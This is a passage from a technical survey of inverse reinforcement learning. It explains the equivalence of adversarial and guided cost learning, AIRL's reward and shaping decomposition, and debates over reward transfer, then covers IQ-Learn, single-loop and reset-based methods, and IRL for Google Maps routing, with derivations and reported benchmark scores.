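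Here $D$ is the probability that the trajectory came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. Training adjusts only the cost function $c$ and the number $Z$. In code, the change is to subtract $\log q(\tau)$ from the classifier's score before converting it into a probability.

The driver from the taxi section uses three routes on 20, 20 and 60 per cent of trips. Once the learner does the same, $D$ is one half for every route, but the cost function inside it still differs between routes. $D$ can only be one half if $e^{-c}/Z=q$, so the cost of each route is $-\log q-\log Z$. The motorway route therefore has a lower cost than either of the others by $\log(0.6/0.2)\approx1.1$, which is the same preference that the maximum entropy method found.

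### Three facts that make it guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator against a policy is the same algorithm as guided cost learning. Let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and let $\tilde\mu=\frac12(e^{-c}/Z+q)$ be the program's estimate of its density. Up to a constant, the discriminator's loss is

$$\log Z+\mathbb{E}_p[c]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]+2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu]$$

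The first fact concerns $Z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\right]$$

This is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function $Z$, with demonstrations mixed into the samples as in guided cost learning. Training the classifier therefore also estimates $Z$.

Next, with this value of $Z$, the gradient with respect to the cost function's parameters is

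$$\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla c]-\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{-c}/Z}{\tilde\mu}\,\nabla c\right]$$

Guided cost learning follows the same gradient, as long as the program holds the importance weights fixed while it differentiates.

Finally, suppose the policy minimises $\log(1-D)-\log D$. Substituting the formula for $D$ gives $c+\log q+\log Z$. Its expectation under the policy is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. Guided cost learning trains its controller on the same objective.

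### Energy-based models

Maximum entropy IRL is a special case of an *energy-based model*, which gives any object $x$, such as an image or a sentence, an energy $E(x)$ and a probability $e^{-E(x)}/Z$. Again, $Z$ is hard to compute. The usual methods estimate it by moving from one sample to a similar one in small random steps, and they can take arbitrarily long to move between clusters of likely objects. The equivalence suggests training a generator to supply the samples instead. If we can compute the generator's density, the importance weights correct for the generator's mistakes, so the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased even when the generator is poor. Finn and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Kim and Bengio, which had no such weights and was biased until the generator matched the model.

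A discriminator can help even when we can compute the generator's density and could fit it to the data directly, because the two methods fail differently when the generator is too simple for the data. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the generator can only represent a single bell curve. Direct fitting has to cover both groups, so it centres the curve on the obstacle. Adversarial training tends to fit one side, which loses variety but avoids the obstacle.

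This view of learning algorithms has since spread. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes image generators, language models and IRL as energy-based models that differ mostly in how they handle the partition function and sampling.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues reported no experiments with their algorithm. When Fu, Luo and Levine implemented it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it worked on only the simplest of the four tasks they tried, swinging up a pendulum. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it scored −671, compared with −988 for random actions and 1,811 for the expert.

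The problem was that the discriminator judged whole trajectories. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each provide only 50 examples of expert behaviour, which a neural network can easily memorise, and a single verdict on 1,000 steps tells the learner little about which of them were bad. Estimates based on whole trajectories also vary a lot from sample to sample. Fu and colleagues therefore applied the formula to single steps:

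$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Training with this reward works well. At the optimum, $f(s,a)$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a maximum entropy expert, that is the *advantage* $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the value of the action minus the value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it scores each action by what the expert would do in that environment, so it is the wrong kind of reward to reuse in a different one.

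In the two-state world, the true reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, a maximum entropy expert chooses the action that leads to state 2 on 71 per cent of steps, so $f$ is $\log0.71\approx-0.34$ for that action and $\log0.29\approx-1.24$ for the other. If the actions are then swapped, so that each leads where the other used to, a learner trained on $f$ still prefers the same action, which now takes it to state 1, where the true reward is 0.

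### Splitting off the shaping term

Fu and colleagues' final algorithm, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), replaces $f(s,a)$ with a sum:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping. The program learns $g$ and $h$ together, then keeps $g$ as the reward. A function of the state alone cannot reproduce the advantage, which differs between actions, so $h$ has to account for the difference.

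In the two-state world, $f$ must be −0.34 for any move to state 2 and −1.24 for any move to state 1. Comparing the two moves from state 1 gives $0.9\,(h(2)-h(1))=0.9$, so $h$ is higher by 1 in state 2. Comparing staying in state 2 with staying in state 1 gives

$$\big(g(2)-0.1\,h(2)\big)-\big(g(1)-0.1\,h(1)\big)=0.9\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(2)-g(1)=1$$

This is the true difference in reward. If someone swaps the actions, a learner that solves the forward problem again with $g$ will still head for state 2.

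The general theorem is that, at the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the expert's value function plus a constant. It requires the true reward to depend only on the state, the dynamics to be deterministic, and the states to be connected in a particular way. Fu and colleagues also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

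### What happens without each condition

Many experts care about their actions as well as where they end up. A driver may want to save fuel, for instance, and if fuel use isn't part of the state, $g(s)$ can't represent that preference. Letting $g$ depend on the action doesn't solve the problem, because $g(s,a)$ can then equal the entire advantage, with $h$ at zero. This gives the same reward that failed when the actions were swapped.

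Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose one action reaches a goal 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Both can produce the same transition, so $f$ has the same value for both in that case, although their advantages differ. Gleave and Toyer point out that the advantage may then not equal any function of the two states. Fu and colleagues suggest treating $f$ as a noisy estimate of the advantage in such cases, and the split between reward and shaping becomes approximate.

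The connectedness condition, which Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*, is the least intuitive. It requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, on which every move goes to a neighbouring square of the other colour, so no link joins a white square to a black one. An algorithm can then add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from every black one. With $\gamma=0.9$, these changes cancel along any path, apart from a constant that depends on the colour of the first square, so the expert's behaviour fits the altered reward equally well. But if a later version of the grid lets the agent stand still, it can collect an extra 9 per step for ever by staying on a white square.

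Adding a "stay" action to the *training* grid would link all the squares and remove the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues write that their test environments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, meet it.

The theorem also describes only the endpoint of training, and AIRL isn't guaranteed to reach it. AIRL's connection to maximum entropy IRL is exact only without discounting, but people routinely use AIRL with discounting. The expert also has to act somewhat randomly for its demonstrations to show how much worse its second choice is. The manual for the imitation code library states this requirement in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*.

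### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only one state carried a reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version that also used actions recovered a shaped reward.

They then set up two harder tests of transfer. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a maze, going round a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs for the test. In both cases they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. For comparison, they also ran a policy that GAIL had trained in the original environment, without retraining it. The table gives average scores over five runs, where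 higher is better.

| What carried over to the new environment | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL's reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL's reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method's reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The reward that used actions did slightly worse than the copied policy, because it rewarded the learner for taking the old path, which the wall now blocked. The two versions of AIRL were otherwise the same, so this is direct evidence that restricting the reward to states matters.

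The ant's result is more mixed. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn towards its target and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. None of the alternatives got it to move forwards at all. But its score with the state-only reward was only 41 per cent of what the same training method achieved with the true reward.

Two details of the set-up probably helped. The reward $g$ was a linear function of the state, and only $h$ was a neural network, which limited the arbitrary values $g$ could take in states nobody visited. Fu and colleagues also found that a reward tends to lose the information that guided earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. They reduced this problem by including the learner's attempts from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

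Leaving actions out of the reward lowers performance when nothing changes between training and test. On HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions in the reward and 892 without them. A designer may therefore have to choose between a reward that imitates well and one that transfers well. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to avoid this choice by letting the reward depend on actions while tying the shaping term to *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence the agent has over what happens next.

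### Later disputes about transfer

Several teams reported poor transfer when they used AIRL. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) defends the method with a theoretical argument and an experimental one.

The theoretical argument replaces decomposability with a condition on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities under the expert's policy: the rank of $P-I$ must be one less than the number of states. Zhang and colleagues show that a large random matrix almost always meets this condition. But in such a matrix any state can lead directly to any other, whereas a point in a maze can only move to nearby positions. They extend the proof to cover a limited number of obstacles, but in their simulations the matrix deviated from the predicted behaviour as barriers got wider.

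There is also a simpler objection. Consider a world where state A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Then

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 1, as required. But an agent in this world never makes a choice, so its behaviour can't reveal anything about its reward. The rank condition is therefore not enough to identify a reward, and this part of the defence fails.

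The experimental argument is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. They compared PPO with an off-policy method, soft actor-critic (SAC), and found that rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best. On three maze transfers and two ant transfers, including an ant with legs twice as long, this performed almost as well as training on the true reward. They argue that old data makes the updates noisier, which disrupts the recovery of the reward. They tested only these two families of tasks, with five random seeds.

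Other researchers doubt that one environment can provide enough information. The earlier result, that two experts determine the reward if their dynamics differ enough, assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this condition on the dynamics can't guarantee transfer when the observer has only demonstrations. If the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward. They give an algorithm with guarantees for learning from several experts' demonstrations.

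Errors can also carry over from the first environment to the second. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the usual two-stage procedure, which uses only recorded data to learn a reward in one environment and then plan with it in another. It proposes solving both stages together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error, the mismatch in the first environment's Bellman equation. *ConTraIRL* (2026) addresses the harder case where goals change along with the dynamics, so the algorithm has to separate differences in behaviour caused by the goals from those caused by the dynamics.

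AIRL has worked fairly well on real data. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from records of Arctic shipping, then trained new policies from scratch on the frozen rewards. With a nonlinear AIRL reward, the new policies reached held-out destinations in 59 per cent of episodes, compared with 9 per cent for random actions. The state-only term $g$ from the original AIRL design transferred best, at 81 per cent. A related method that also infers hidden context matched the 59 per cent, even though the policy trained alongside its reward reached only 4 per cent. This reverses the almond-pouring result, where the original policy worked and the reward didn't. The study attributes reliable transfer mainly to the form of the reward and the stability of training.

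The most recent re-examination, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), varied how much the environments differed. When all of them revealed the same information about the reward, every method, including plain imitation, did about equally well. As the environments became more diverse, IRL, GAIL and behavioural cloning all stopped improving if their demonstrations came from a single environment. The paper proves that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has a bias that grows with this diversity, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't remove it. Its algorithm instead chooses which environment the expert should demonstrate in next. In the most varied collections, it picked environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the one least like the rest.

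### Fewer demonstrations, but not fewer steps

Recovering a reward takes little more data than imitation alone. Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL the same number of environment steps and 50 demonstrations per task, and the two performed about equally well. AIRL scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah and GAIL scored 1,643, while on the unmodified ant AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL scored 1,359. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief that IRL is less efficient than direct imitation because it learns a policy indirectly, through a reward.

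*Using* the reward takes a lot of computation, though, because every new environment requires solving a new forward problem. If each training run takes 25 million steps, as in most of Ho and Ermon's harder tasks, learning a reward in one environment and reusing it in four others would take 125 million steps. Running GAIL separately in all five would take the same number of steps but require five sets of demonstrations instead of one, so a reusable reward mainly saves the expert's time.

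Off-policy learning, which reuses old experience, changes this calculation only partly. It cut the steps needed for imitation to about a tenth, but if Zhang and colleagues are right, using it while learning the reward spoils the reward. It would still be safe for training the later policies, so learning the reward would become the stage that needs the most steps.

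## Three algorithms that avoid repeated full reinforcement learning

Adversarial methods reduce the computation in the classic loop to about that of one forward problem, but their training is unstable, and the learner can still take most of its steps in states the expert never visited. Since 2021, researchers have reduced computation in three other ways. IQ-Learn learns a value function and derives both the policy and the reward from it. Single-loop maximum-likelihood IRL improves the policy by one step for each change to the reward. Expert resets make each forward problem easier by starting the learner at states from the demonstrations.

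### Learning the value function first

Computing the soft value function $Q(s,a)$ of maximum causal entropy IRL from a reward means solving the forward problem. Going from $Q$ back to the reward takes one subtraction, and Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, built their algorithm on this:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

This is the soft Bellman equation rearranged. As before, $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one, so searching over Q-functions covers the same possibilities as searching over rewards.

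In the two-state world, with a true reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 and $\gamma=0.9$, the values are:

| Present state | $Q$ for moving to state 1 | $Q$ for moving to state 2 | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 11.17 | 12.07 | 12.41 |
| State 2 | 12.17 | 13.07 | 13.41 |

The values in each row differ by 0.9, so the policy chooses state 2 on 71 per cent of steps. The reward for going from state 1 to state 2 is $12.07-0.9\times13.41=0$, and the reward for staying in state 2 is $13.07-0.9\times13.41=1$.

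### Why the adversarial game disappears

In terms of rewards, IRL maximises the same objective as in the derivation of GAIL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]+H(\pi)\big)-\psi(r)$$

with the occupancy measures $\rho$ scaled to add up to 1. The maximum over policies is the inner loop. But the best total that any policy can earn, including the bonus for randomness, is by definition the soft value of the starting state, multiplied here by $1-\gamma$ because of the scaling. If the program searches over $Q$, it can compute that value directly. With a penalty on squared rewards, whose strength depends on a constant $\alpha$, the problem becomes

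$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[r_Q(s,a)-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\,r_Q(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

In GAIL, the policy and the discriminator adapt to each other in turn, so each can undo the other's progress. In IQ-Learn, any change to $Q$ changes the reward and the best policy for that reward together, so the policy has no separate discriminator to keep up with. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$ for suitable penalties, so any local maximum is also a global one. The proof treats $Q$ as a table of numbers, and a neural network's parameters can still get stuck at a poor solution.

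When actions are continuous, a program can't sum over all of them to compute $V$, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate the formula. Training again alternates between two networks, although the policy now has a definite target for each $Q$.

Estimating $V$ only at starting states also led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues therefore used an equivalent average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over recorded steps, half from the learner and half from the expert. A version that uses only the expert's steps needs no interaction with the environment. With one demonstration, it matched the expert at swinging up a two-link pendulum and nearly matched the expert at balancing a pole.

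### How well IQ-Learn imitates

Garg and colleagues gave each method a single demonstration of each of five simulated locomotion tasks. IQ-Learn reached at least about 93 per cent of the expert's score on all five. On the humanoid task it scored 5,227, while GAIL scored 233 and Discriminator-Actor-Critic scored 381. On three Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn matched or approached the expert after about 300,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning methods with access to the true reward need more than a million steps.

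Later comparisons were less favourable. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also used one demonstration per task. They found IQ-Learn's training unstable and got between 74 and 83 per cent of the expert's score on three of the tasks. For the other two, they copied the published scores because they couldn't match them. Their version of GAIL scored 3,016 on the humanoid, so much of IQ-Learn's original lead there may reflect how Garg and colleagues had set up GAIL. (On the walker, GAIL did far worse in the newer comparison.)

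In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones. IQ-Learn then performed worse than behavioural cloning on some tasks and showed signs of instability on others. The researchers suspect this is because IQ-Learn has to represent the environment's randomness inside $Q$.

### What kind of reward comes out

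On the simulated hopper, IQ-Learn's rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily. Their formulas show why. With the squared penalty, the best reward against a policy $\pi$ is

$$r(s,a)=2\alpha\left(1-\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right)$$

The reward is positive wherever the learner visits less often than the expert and zero wherever they visit equally often, so it depends on the dynamics for the same reason as GAIL's discriminator. At the end of training, the reward is usually still nonzero in some places because the bonus for randomness keeps the learned policy from matching the expert exactly.

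### Placing blocks on a chip

A learned reward of this kind can still be useful if the dynamics hardly change. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied IQ-Learn to computer chip layout. A designer positions large blocks, such as memory, before software places the smaller parts around them. Earlier reinforcement learning systems mostly rewarded short wires between the blocks, but experts also consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as awkward gaps and notches.

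Chen and colleagues had the finished layouts but not the order in which the expert placed the blocks, so they assumed an order and turned each layout into a step-by-step demonstration. They trained one model on 50 layouts of a single chip, computed the reward from $Q$, and trained placement policies on that reward with PPO. IQ-Learn avoided solving the forward problem repeatedly, but training a policy on its reward still required ordinary reinforcement learning.

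To check the learned reward, they counted how often it ranked the expert's position for a block above a set of random alternatives. On the chip used for training, it did so 78 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a reward based on wire length. On a very different chip, the rates were 38 per cent for the learned reward, 14 per cent for wire length and 9 per cent for an untrained model. A second reward, trained on comparisons between the expert's positions and random ones, scored 100 per cent on the training chip and 9 per cent on the different one.

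On seven new chips, the policies trained on IQ-Learn's reward produced layouts with 9 per cent less wiring on average than the same network trained to shorten wires. This is possible because the reward for shortening wires counts only estimated wiring between the large blocks. Congestion also fell, but the method ranked third of five on the worst timing delay. Even on the training chip, its wiring was 12 per cent longer than the expert's. Simple dynamics probably help the transfer to new chips, since placing a block has the same predictable effect on every chip.

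### The objection to reading rewards from values

Zeng and colleagues argue that IQ-Learn saves computation but makes the reward less accurate. A trained network never satisfies the soft Bellman equation exactly, and the reward is a small difference between two large numbers. If a network overestimates the 12.07 in the two-state table by 1 per cent, the chance of choosing that action rises only from 71 to 73.5 per cent, which barely affects the imitation. But the reward for that action rises from 0 to 0.12, when the rewards of the two states differ by only 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values are about ten times larger, so a 1 per cent overestimate changes the reward by more than that difference.

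Swamy and colleagues add that a value function contains information about the dynamics, which the learner must use samples to learn and then filter out. Demonstrations from cars with different tyres could share a reward function, but each car would need its own $Q$.

### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues therefore keep a separate reward function $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. They look for the parameters under which the expert's actions are most probable, assuming that the expert follows the soft optimal policy for $r_\theta$. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that this has the same solution as maximum entropy IRL. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

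1. Estimate the soft value function $Q$ of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Run the new policy for one trajectory and draw one of the expert's demonstrations.
4. Change $\theta$ by a small multiple $\beta$ of the difference between the two:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t^E,a_t^E)-\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

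This is the gradient from the taxi study, except that the program compares the expert with a policy that is only partly trained. If the reward changes too quickly, the policy falls behind and the gradient becomes misleading. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap in round $k$ between the current policy's soft values and those of the best policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert$$

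where $L$ measures how strongly the values respond to the reward parameters. One policy improvement shrinks the old gap by a factor of $\gamma$, and the reward update adds a new one. If every update has size $\delta$, the gap settles at no more than $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $200L\delta$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The reward therefore has to change slowly while the policy catches up.

With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ rounds, the average error in the policy and the average squared gradient both shrink like $1/\sqrt K$, so halving either one takes about four times as many rounds. Guided cost learning and GAIL had already alternated between reward and policy in this way, but Zeng and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for neural-network rewards. The guarantee is only of convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. That point is the best reward when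 the reward is linear in its features, but may not be otherwise. The proof also assumes exact values in step 1, whereas the experiments used a few soft actor-critic updates.

With one demonstration per task, the better of the algorithm's two versions reached 84 to 101 per cent of the expert's score on the five locomotion tasks. It beat f-IRL, an earlier single-loop method with no such proof, by only 1 to 9 per cent.

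Zeng and colleagues tested transfer with the simulated ant from the AIRL experiments, whose front legs stop working. In one version, they trained each method on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the healthy one. In the other, they learned a reward on the healthy ant, froze that reward, and used it to train a new policy for the disabled ant.

| Method | Old demonstrations, disabled ant | Frozen reward, disabled ant |
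|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −11.8 | −1.0 |
| AIRL | −5.4 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 188.9 | 156.5 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood, state-only reward | 221.5 | 187.7 |
| True reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

IQ-Learn failed both times, as the objection predicts. But its usual reward depends on actions, and Fu and colleagues had found that AIRL's action-dependent reward fails on this ant too, so the result doesn't show that computing rewards from $Q$ caused the failure. Garg and colleagues had also proposed a state-only version of IQ-Learn, which would have made a fairer comparison. The 130.3 for AIRL is identical to Fu and colleagues' published figure, so it probably comes from their paper, not a new run. The best frozen reward gave 59 per cent of the true reward's score, and training on the old demonstrations again did better than reusing it.

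### Starting from the expert's states

Single-loop training reduces how often the learner has to solve a forward problem, but it doesn't make exploration easier. In the 30-step tree from the section on driving styles, a learner that starts at the root may still have to search a billion endpoints. Swamy and colleagues address this by letting the learner start at states from the demonstrations.

Suppose the reward is at the leftmost endpoint, where the expert always ends up. The learner starts at the expert's last junction, tries both turns and finds that left leads to the reward. It then starts one junction earlier and tries both turns, using what it has just learned for the rest of the trip. Again, left leads to the reward. By the time it has worked back to the root, it has made 60 trials with 930 steps in total.

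This method can miss a reward that a wrong guess has put in a distant part of the tree. Swamy and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter. Let $f_i$ be the guessed rewards, $\pi_i$ the policies trained on them, $\bar\pi$ an equal mixture of those policies, and $J$ the total reward. Then for the true reward $r$,

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big]+\text{regret}$$

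The regret measures how much better a single fixed guess would have separated the expert from the learner, and it shrinks over the rounds. The learner therefore only has to do as well as the expert on each guess, which is much easier than finding the best policy for that guess.

For $T$ steps per trajectory, $|A|$ actions and an allowed training error of $\epsilon$, each round needs at most on the order of

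$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

environment steps to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of policies and reward functions under consideration. Doubling the depth of the tree makes this about 16 times larger, while the number of endpoints goes from a billion to a billion billion.

### Mistakes at the first step

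Practising from the expert's states can hide an early mistake. For example, suppose a learner walks a 100-step path along a cliff and loses one point for every step after a fall. It falls at the first step 10 per cent of the time and never falls anywhere else. If its practice runs start at random points along the path, one in 100 starts at the first step, so its average training error is only 0.001 per step. In a real run, it loses about 10 points on average. In general, an average training error of $\epsilon$ can lead to a loss of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

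Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but resets can still help because the learner sees where its mistakes lead. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a corridor with three rows, where the goal is to stay out of the bottom row and the expert always walks in the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes slips down a row at the second step. A cloned learner copies the expert and stays in the middle at the first step, so a slip puts it in the bottom row. A learner that practises the whole route learns to move up first, so that a slip only returns it to the middle.

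Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts each practice run at an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and at the normal start otherwise. They tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks and two large mazes for a four-legged robot. They used 25 demonstrations for each walking or running task and an existing dataset for the mazes. FILTER learned significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 worked best for walking and running, where the learner also has to learn how to get up to speed, and setting it to 1 worked best in the mazes.

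In the maze experiments, Swamy and colleagues also trained the policy on the expert's own steps and pulled it towards the expert's actions. When Ren and colleagues later ran FILTER on a large maze without mixing in expert data, it scored zero.

### Mixing expert data into training

Resets also require a simulator that can start from any state, because a real robot can't start halfway through a movement at full speed. Ren and colleagues looked for ways to get the same benefit without such a simulator. Their first algorithm, HyPE, trains the value function on a mixture of the learner's steps and the expert's, so the learner gets examples of good behaviour even if it hasn't found any itself. The second, HyPER, learns a model of the dynamics from the same mixture and performs the resets inside that model.

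Both learned faster than FILTER, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning on locomotion tasks with random disturbances. HyPER ran for only 150,000 environment steps, a little over four hours at ten decisions a second, while the other methods ran for a million. Ren and colleagues suggest that their algorithms did better than FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states. FILTER, however, can work with demonstrations that don't include actions.

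In the large maze, HyPE made some progress but overtook behavioural cloning only when Ren and colleagues added real resets. HyPER overtook cloning without real resets, and matched HyPE with resets using about a tenth as many environment steps. However, errors in HyPER's learned model can add up with the square of the task's length, while HyPE's guarantee needs strong assumptions about the task and the value functions. Like HyPER, Han and colleagues' robot arm relied on planning in a learned model.

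### When the learner can't follow the expert

The guarantees for resets and for hybrid training assume that the learner can behave exactly like the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that can't. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be too weak to reach that point, so practising from there is wasted effort.

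No algorithm can be efficient in every such case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner can ask how good any action would be for the expert. They therefore compare, at each of the expert's states, the best possible improvement to the current policy with the best improvement that the learner's own policies can make, and require the average gap $\epsilon_\Pi$ to be small for every reward and policy. The learner's unavoidable loss is then at most $T\epsilon_\Pi$, which grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

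Their algorithm, GUITAR, also starts practice runs at states from weaker demonstrations that the learner *can* reproduce, such as earlier attempts by a similar robot. It still learns the reward from the expert's data alone. How much the extra states help depends on how well they cover the states the best achievable policy would visit. If that policy spends ten times as long in some state as the weaker demonstrator did, the extra data helps correspondingly less. In tests on simulated control and locomotion tasks, data with better coverage led to better results.

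### Shaping the reward to shorten planning

Potential-based shaping can also make the forward problem easier, because it can reduce how far ahead a learner must look without changing the best policy. In a long corridor with a reward only at the end, a learner at the entrance has to plan the whole route. If the potential of each square is its optimal value, a correct step earns 0 and a wrong one earns a negative reward, so the learner only needs to look one step ahead. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) set the potential halfway between a state's optimal value and the value of its best action when all later actions are random. In a 5 by 5 grid, over 500 training runs, a standard deep learning method found the best policy faster with the shaped reward than with the original one. With a reward from maximum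 entropy IRL, the same method got stuck before reaching the goal.

Cooke and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that it does not yet make IRL faster. They computed the potential from the optimal values, which requires having already solved the forward problem. They suggest that a future algorithm could instead update the potential from its current estimates while it learns the reward. Their derivation also has a gap, because they chose the potential to minimise an upper bound on planning depth, but at that potential the bound contains the logarithm of a negative number.

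## Route recommendation in Google Maps

On a road network the dynamics are known and certain, because a turn into a street always leads to that street, so the forward problem is much easier than it is for a robot arm. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) kept the inner loop that other researchers had tried to drop in newer methods, and worked on reducing the computation each pass requires. They started with the maximum entropy model from the Pittsburgh taxi study and applied it to Google's map of the world.

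### Travel time plus penalties

A route recommender has to weigh travel time against tolls, directness and road surface. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, notes that people's preferences also vary with the vehicle and the place. Google's existing rule took the predicted travel time and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

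In nine metropolitan areas, these penalties raised the share of car trips where the recommended route exactly matched the one driven, from 40.3 to 42.7 per cent. For two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, they lowered it from 45.1 to 44.8 per cent. Retuning the penalties for every vehicle and region would take a lot of trial and error.

The demonstrations are trips that people made with the app's navigation running, so nobody had to make trips specifically to provide data. A program matched the GPS positions to road segments, and Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor matches or unusual length. The remaining trips were made over two weeks. The average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

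The program learns a zero or negative reward for each segment from these trips. Learning a reward suits this task better than learning a policy because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination. With 200 million places, a table of policies would need entries for $4\times10^{16}$ pairs of place and destination, but one set of segment rewards works for every destination. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best path, whereas a learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

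### One pass in 1,900 years

The road graph has about 200 million states. The paper reports 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, although its abstract refers to hundreds of millions of demonstrations.

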